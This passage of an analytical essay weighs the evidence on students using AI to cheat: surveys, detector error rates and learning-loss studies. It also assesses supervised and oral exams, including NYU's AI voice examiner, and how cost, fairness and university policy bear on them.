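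Chirikov describes an earlier study with a different design, in which Hausman and colleagues compared the same students' grades in courses with take-home and in-class assessment at an Israeli university, before and after ChatGPT. They also found that grades rose and bunched together where students worked at home.

### What students admit

Chirikov also worked on the largest survey of undergraduates' AI use, published in *Science* in May 2026. More than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities took the survey in spring 2024. He discussed the results in an interview with Kapoor, who writes for UC Berkeley. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least monthly. At least 9% of the users reported using it to cheat, which would be about 6% of all the students. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users, but the survey can't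 show whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

Those numbers are much lower than talk of a cheating crisis would suggest, partly because the survey is old. Chirikov says it already feels like it's "from a past life", and students now use AI more. Gioino cites a figure that 57% of American college students use it in coursework every week. The samples differ, so the gap isn't an exact growth rate. But if students who use AI often are still more likely to cheat, the 2024 figure is probably too low for 2026.

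The survey used indirect questions about cheating to make honest answers easier. That helps when students are embarrassed, but they still had to recognize that what they did was against the rules, which varied from one course to the next. A student who asked a chatbot for a thesis and then wrote the essay herself might sincerely answer no. The survey also counts students who cheated, whether on one quiz or on every paper, while Shirky's argument depends on how much of the work AI does.

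The share of students who report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by Paustian and Slinger in which 39% of students admitted using AI to answer exam or quiz questions, but only 7% said it had written entire assignments.

The *Science* study also found less cheating in science and engineering than in other fields, and particularly little among biology students. O'Brien (2026) warns that such differences may give an incomplete picture when the technology is changing so quickly. In early 2024 chatbots were already good at essays, but students in technical subjects may have had less use for them. Two years later, the highly mathematical content of Serrano's course did not prevent cheating.

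### Detectors

Shirky rejected AI detectors because of their false positives. Chirikov told Kapoor that newer detectors are better at finding AI text, but that students can run their work through "humanizers", services that rewrite text or code to look human-made. A detector's accuracy therefore depends partly on how hard students try to evade it, and tests on unaltered chatbot text will overstate that accuracy.

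Even a low false-positive rate adds up. Suppose that a university has 20,000 students who each hand in ten papers a term, and that AI wrote 20,000 of the 200,000 papers. Suppose also that its detector wrongly flags 1% of human papers and misses 20% of AI papers. The results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 AI papers | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 180,000 human papers | 1,800 | 178,200 |

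About one flag in ten would be false, putting 1,800 honest students' papers under suspicion each term. In a class of 30 with three AI papers per assignment, the teacher would wrongly suspect a student about once every four assignments. If AI wrote only 2,000 of the university's papers, there would be far fewer to catch, and more than half of all flags would be false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the 1,800 to 180. A university might tolerate that many errors if a flag only led to a conversation with the student, but hardly if it led to punishment.

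So Shirky's objection is partly about numbers, and better software could weaken it. Two problems would remain. The first is that AI use is hard to prove. When a student plagiarizes, the teacher can usually find the original and compare the two texts. A detector gives only a probability, and the student can deny using AI. Chirikov says proving AI use can take a lot of time even after a teacher has detected it. Administrators at Brown told Serrano to report each case individually, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. His evidence was persuasive about the class as a whole, but any one student could have come up with a clumsy proof without AI.

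The other problem is that a detector examines only wording. A student can ask a chatbot for an argument, the evidence for it and the obvious objections, then write the essay in her own words. Even a perfect detector would correctly classify that essay as human-written. The student who wrote in The Point thought that most of her classmates used AI in roughly this way. This may be the more serious problem for a teacher who wants to know whether students can construct an argument.

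### Gentler remedies

Brown's experience with gentler remedies resembles NYU's, and the evidence is no more systematic. Serrano's students had signed an honour code, and he reminded them of it afterwards. Sylvia Kuo, who teaches economics at Brown, grades homework on effort, which should remove much of the reason to cheat. She told The Brown Daily Herald that she still gets "weird answers" that reach a solution using terms that don't match what she taught. This is some evidence against the hope that gentler grading will make students do their own work, although Kuo can't know how many more would have used AI if she graded for correctness.

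Krause's remedy, better assignments, is harder to judge from the Texas data. Chirikov's measure counts a generic essay prompt and a carefully designed one as the same writing task, so the rise in grades is an average over teachers who redesigned their assignments and teachers who didn't. Whatever teachers did wasn't enough to prevent grade inflation overall, but some may have prevented it in their own courses. A useful trial would randomly give some sections of a course the old assignments and others the new ones, then test all the students under supervision.

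The data are more encouraging about keeping take-home work but making it count for less, a remedy Shirky's argument leaves out. Courses where it made up less than 30% of the grade showed little sign of grade inflation from AI. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, another Brown economist, has lowered the weight of homework after seeing perfect homework and poor tests. Serrano is going further and giving his weekly homework no weight. Counting homework for less protects the grade, but supervised exams have to make up the rest, and students can still skip the homework.

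### Whether students learn less

Shirky later said that learning loss worried him more than cheating. Learning loss is also harder to measure, because a good essay no longer shows that its author learned anything, and a low exam score may have many causes. Kuo says her students' exam scores fell over the past year, although the content has stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She says this is because they aren't using their own brains to study.

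The largest effects come from a study, summarized by The Decoder, that tracked more than 26,000 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in central China for 30 months. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their homework took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their exam scores were 20% lower. The long-term loss on entrance exams was 18 to 24% and took about two years to appear in full. Losses were largest among the best students.

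This is the pattern Shirky would predict, and the study is impressively large. However, tracking pupils gives weaker evidence than assigning AI at random, because those who start using it may already be losing interest in school or falling behind for other reasons. A 20% fall in six months is also large enough to deserve some suspicion until other researchers find something similar. And these were schoolchildren, who may have less control over how they study than undergraduates do.

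The 2024 study of GPT-4 that Shirky cited in April 2025 makes a more direct comparison, and it also found that students did better with the software and then worse without it. That is what one would expect if the software had been doing the thinking. Students might not notice the harm because their work seems to be going well until the test.

In Texas, however, grades didn't fall in the writing and coding courses that rely on exams. They should have fallen if AI were badly damaging what students learn in these courses. Teachers may have graded more generously as exam answers got worse, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. But it doesn't support an effect as large as the Chinese one, or the hope that AI has made students much better at exams.

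Preparation can still matter when students have AI. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* reports an experiment in a graduate course on time series, the statistics of data collected over time. Two groups of students each had AI for one of two midterms, and the researchers recorded their screens. Access to AI was associated with higher scores only when students had prepared adequately. Students earned those scores with AI available, so the results don't show that anyone learned more. They do suggest that performance on an exam with AI can still depend on what a student knows, at least when the questions are hard enough for the AI available at the time. But Serrano also made his take-home midterm harder than usual, and 40 students got everything right.

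## Whether supervised and oral exams work for large and varied classes

Supervised exams may give more trustworthy grades, but universities have to be able to run them. Shirky conceded that in-class conversation won't work in a lecture class of hundreds. Oral exams outside class might work, depending on how long each one lasts and who asks the questions.

### Examiner hours

At 15 minutes per student, one examiner needs 7.5 hours for a class of 30 and 75 hours for a class of 300, not counting breaks or missed appointments. Adding a second examiner to check the first would double the examiner hours.

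Oral exams add less work if they replace marking. A teacher who spends 15 minutes on each paper already spends 75 hours on 300 papers, and handwritten essays take at least as long to read as typed ones. According to Gecker, Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell, has replaced marking in this way. His 70 students still hand in written problem sets several times a semester, but instead of grading these, he and his teaching assistants grade a 20-minute session in which each student answers questions about the work. One round takes a little over 23 hours, shared between them. In another Cornell engineering course, the professor gives each of 180 students a four-minute mock interview, for a total of 12 hours. Four minutes may be enough to identify a student who doesn't understand the work they handed in, but it is hardly enough to rank 180 students.

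At Princeton, Bell gave students in a couple of large lecture courses long lists of terms from the reading and lectures. In a 15-minute appointment, he or an assistant picked terms at random and asked the student to identify them and discuss their significance. The answers varied enormously, and he felt they showed very well who had learned the material. But he left the oral exam out of a large course the following spring because he could not examine everyone himself and thought it unfair to ask each assistant for more than a day of unpaid extra work. Paying each assistant $25 an hour for ten hours would cost $250, which is not much for Princeton, but Bell worries that most universities are cutting teaching jobs just when they need more examiners.

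During the pandemic, Huihui Qi, an engineering professor at the University of California, San Diego, began a three-year study of how to scale up oral exams. Gecker reports that several universities have since invited her to run workshops or discuss her research, a sign of demand more than of success. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) summarizes more specific results reported by computing teachers. Reckinger and Reckinger had teaching assistants give oral exams in courses with hundreds of students. Students from different demographic groups described the experience positively, and their stress fell after the first exam. Ohmann and Novak tried an oral final with a scripted grading scheme at more than one institution, and found that students liked it and instructors were confident in what it measured.

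Oral exams can work in a large course if the university has enough assistants, but the hours of examining still grow with enrolment. Different examiners are consistent only if they follow a script. However, students examined earlier can then pass the questions to friends examined later, and an examiner who sticks closely to the script gives up some of the follow-up questions that make an oral exam hard to fake.

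### NYU's AI examiner

Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos, who teach a course on managing AI products at NYU's business school, built an exam with no human examiner. It combines Shirky's format with the cheap assessment that Gans wants. They built it because students were handing in thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision in their own work when questioned in class.

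*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes an oral final exam conducted by a voice agent, software that listens and replies aloud. Students can log in at any time during a nine-day window. After an identity check, the agent asks about the student's project, including the choice of data, the modelling decisions and the ways it could fail. It then discusses a business case from the course, making up its questions as it goes. Three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) each grade the transcript out of 20. They read one another's scores and reasons and may revise their own, and Claude then combines the results into a final grade with written feedback. The course used the exam for 36 students in fall 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

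The Decoder gave the cost as 42 cents per student. That is a little low, because a $99 monthly subscription covered the speaking time, and charging all of it to the 36 fall exams would bring the cost to about $3 each. For classes too big for the subscription, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate $3.40 per half-hour exam, or about $3,400 for 1,000 students. They estimate $25,000 for human graders, but that assumes two graders per student. At the same $25 an hour, having one assistant examine each student for 15 minutes would cost $1,875 for a class of 300, against roughly $500 for the same exams with the software. The software is still much cheaper, but human examiners are not prohibitively expensive. Finding assistants and scheduling 300 appointments may be the harder problem.

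The graders disagreed at first. In the fall, Gemini's average was 3.3 points higher than Claude's, and all three models gave the same score on only 29% of the individual ratings. This rose to 74% after they read one another's reasoning. In the spring, it rose from 49% to 86%. However, graders who see each other's scores may converge on the same mistake. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that they can't rule this out, though they think the models' written arguments look like real revision. Ipeirotis also told Washington Square News (2026) that the models graded more consistently than he did. Consistency is necessary for a valid grade but not sufficient. There would be stronger evidence that the grades are valid if experienced teachers who listened to the same exams ranked the students in the same order.

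The exams were less uniform than the grading. In the fall they lasted from nine to 41 minutes, so some students had far more opportunity than others to show what they knew or make mistakes. The agent also chose the business case that term. In the spring a separate program drew the case at random, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos now advise against ever leaving random choices to a language model.

Students complained that the agent asked several questions at once and that its intense voice made them anxious and hurt their performance. Ipeirotis thought the stacked questions would be easy to fix, but he was still testing changes to the voice. One student told Gecker that the conversation had odd pauses and that talking to a blank screen was awkward. In a survey after the fall exam, 70% of students said the format tested their understanding better, but 83% found it more stressful and only 13% preferred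 it to a written exam. The class was small and had chosen to study AI products, so other students might like the format even less. The survey results roughly match the headline on Shirky's op-ed, that students hate such exams and universities need them.

Shirky wanted students to do their work in front of a teacher, but these students took the exam at home. They had to record themselves by webcam, which deters outside help but doesn't prevent it, since a second chatbot could listen to the questions and suggest answers. Students could take the same exam in a row of booths with one proctor, but they would no longer be able to choose any hour in nine days, and some will find ways to cheat there too. Even a supervised exam would do little to build the closer relationship between teachers and students that Shirky also hoped for.

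### Fairness and measurement

Shirky conceded that timed work may favour fast thinkers, and it can also lower the grades of students who write slowly by hand. Universities try to correct for this with accommodations for students with disabilities, such as extra time or a quiet room. RealClearBooks' *Accommodation Nation* describes how hard these have become to provide. The University of Michigan's two testing centres for students with disabilities often fill up, and professors then have to arrange extra seating and supervision. At the University of Chicago, according to the physicist Juan Collar, so many students now use the low-distraction rooms that these have become more distracting than the main classrooms.

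Those accounts concern ordinary exams, and replacing more take-home work with blue books would presumably add to the demand. A student who reads slowly can spend an extra evening on a take-home essay without asking permission. Teachers could reduce the demand by giving everyone two hours for an exam that most students can finish in one, but that would not help students who need a quiet room or special software.

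Take-home work has become unfair in another way. In *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams*, Turner (2026) reports that Josh Freeman of the Office for Students, England's university regulator, warned that students who can pay for better AI may get better grades. (The headline names the wrong regulator.) Giving every student the same software, as NYU does with Gemini, reduces that advantage but doesn't make grades a better measure of what students can do alone.

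Oral exams avoid the handwriting problem, and an examiner can rephrase a question that a student has misunderstood. Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced a written final with individual oral exams in 2020 and has kept them because follow-up questions let him check whether students understand a concept. But an oral examiner can't grade anonymously, as a teacher marking blue books can, and may be swayed by a student's confidence, accent or earlier results. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite research in which oral exams became more reliable when examiners shared a grading scheme and set their criteria in advance. That should leave less room for bias, though it can't remove a prejudice that the examiners have in common. Using software to grade a transcript avoids face-to-face judgment, but the transcript may come from speech recognition that makes more mistakes with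 some accents. The positive reports from students of different backgrounds in the Reckingers' courses suggest that the exams were a good experience, but students can't easily tell whether their own grades were biased.

Nerves may be easier to deal with. Carolyn Aslan, who runs Cornell's training in oral exams, recommends explaining the format ahead of time and starting with easy questions. Several of Schaffer's students told Gecker they were nervous at first but came to prefer the oral exam, and the Reckingers found that stress fell after the first exam. Giving several small oral exams during the term may therefore help. With a single oral final, as at NYU, students first face the format when the most depends on it.

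Scores on a short oral exam also depend a good deal on luck. If a student knows 60% of the terms on a long list and the examiner asks about ten of them, the student will get between four and eight right about nine times in ten, so the same knowledge could easily earn 40% or 80%. A written test with 40 short questions would narrow that range from 40 percentage points to about 25. The comparison is somewhat unfair to oral exams, because the examiner learns much more from each answer than whether it is right. But it suggests using a short oral exam to check that students did their work, and basing fine distinctions between grades on something longer.

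Gans objected that students cram for exams and then forget. Many psychology experiments have found that people remember material longer if they practise recalling it than if they reread it, a result called the testing effect. Most of these experiments used written or typed answers, but the benefit comes from the effort of recall, so answering aloud should work too. The effect is a good reason to give frequent small tests, like the three blue book exercises spread over the semester in Bell's seminar. It is a weaker reason to give a big final, because a final comes when the course is over and gives students little further practice. The testing effect is also little evidence of whether students learn to build a long argument, which was the concern of the student who wrote in The Point.

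### Adoption and resistance

Blue book sales were rising before the op-ed appeared. The Cavalier Daily's *Blue books return in an effort to combat AI usage* cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that sales rose in the 2024–25 academic year by more than 30% at Texas A&M University and by 50% at the University of Florida. At the University of California, Berkeley, they rose by 80% over the 2023–24 and 2024–25 academic years. The University of Virginia's bookstore reports a rise of about 27% in the year to April 2026.

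These percentages don't show how common blue books are. Jennifer Lawless, who chairs Virginia's politics department, says they had been dormant there for years, and when sales start low, a few big lecture courses can produce a large percentage increase. Some teachers may be using the booklets for ungraded practice. The figures also exclude oral exams and essays that students type in a supervised room, and they don't measure whether students learned more. Teachers may also use blue books for reasons other than catching cheats. Jennifer Sessions, a historian at Virginia who had not used them for a decade, says they spare students the worry of being falsely accused of using AI.

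Universities are also changing their rules. Bell reports that Princeton's faculty voted to bring back proctored exams after relying on an honour code for more than 130 years. The head of Penn's teaching centre told Gecker there was "a massive shift toward in-person assessments", both written and oral. In September 2026 Times Higher Education reported that European business schools were switching to oral defences and pen-and-paper tests.

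Richard Borcherds, a Berkeley mathematician who won the Fields Medal, has instead stopped grading homework for accuracy and gives credit for handing it in on time, according to *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026). He says that grading for correctness encourages students to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty". He calls his new system "not a very good" one but has nothing better. It removes one reason to cheat, but Kuo at Brown grades homework on effort and still gets suspicious answers, so instructors need another way to assess what students know.

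Some Stanford students have asked for more tests, as The College Fix's *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026) reported in November. In a required winter course, more than 1,200 first-years wrote policy memos on AI and voted on them across more than 70 sections. According to Stanford University's *‘You can’t outsource critical thinking’* (2026), the winners proposed graded oral check-ins and supervised problem-solving sessions, and presented the idea to the provost on 4 May. They wanted other written assignments to count for less so that their workload wouldn't grow.

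Weiner (2026), in *COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies*, reports that by October the programme had added reading quizzes and planned in-class writing for the winter. Quizzes take far less time than the oral check-ins proposed in the winning memo. A single round of 15-minute check-ins for 1,200 students would take 300 hours. The students' votes are evidence against the claim that students simply hate supervised work, though they don't prove that students enjoy being tested, because the assignment asked for a policy that would prevent cheating. These students asked for frequent, low-stakes checks, which are quite different from a three-hour final.

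Experience at Stanford also lends some support to Shirky's idea of required office hours. Jay Hamilton, the vice provost for undergraduate education, says fewer students now come to voluntary office hours. One student told him that Claude is awake at 11:30 at night and "doesn't judge me".

For *Making AI work for students*, the Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, and the charity Advance HE spoke with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions between June and September 2026. They concluded that secure formats that keep AI out will "often be the most effective", because students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being tested, and detectors are unreliable. The conversations are better evidence of what universities are experiencing than of how often students cheat. The regulator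 has not ordered universities to use exams, and it also supports well-designed assignments that include AI.

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, responded that going back to in-person exams "as a whole-institution approach" would be the worst thing universities could do. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reports her reason, which is that analogue assessment tests students' skills poorly. This objection is serious for a course that teaches students to work with AI, but weaker for one that needs to know what they can do without it. Her words also leave room for exams in some courses, so her position may be closer to the regulator's than to the newspaper headlines. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, likewise argues that universities can protect the integrity of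 assessment without scrapping coursework.

The University of Bath has a rule that could give both sides much of what they want. Every assessment there must either take place in a closed, AI-free setting or assume that students will use AI (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026, *Making AI work for students*). The rule therefore excludes take-home essays that merely forbid AI.
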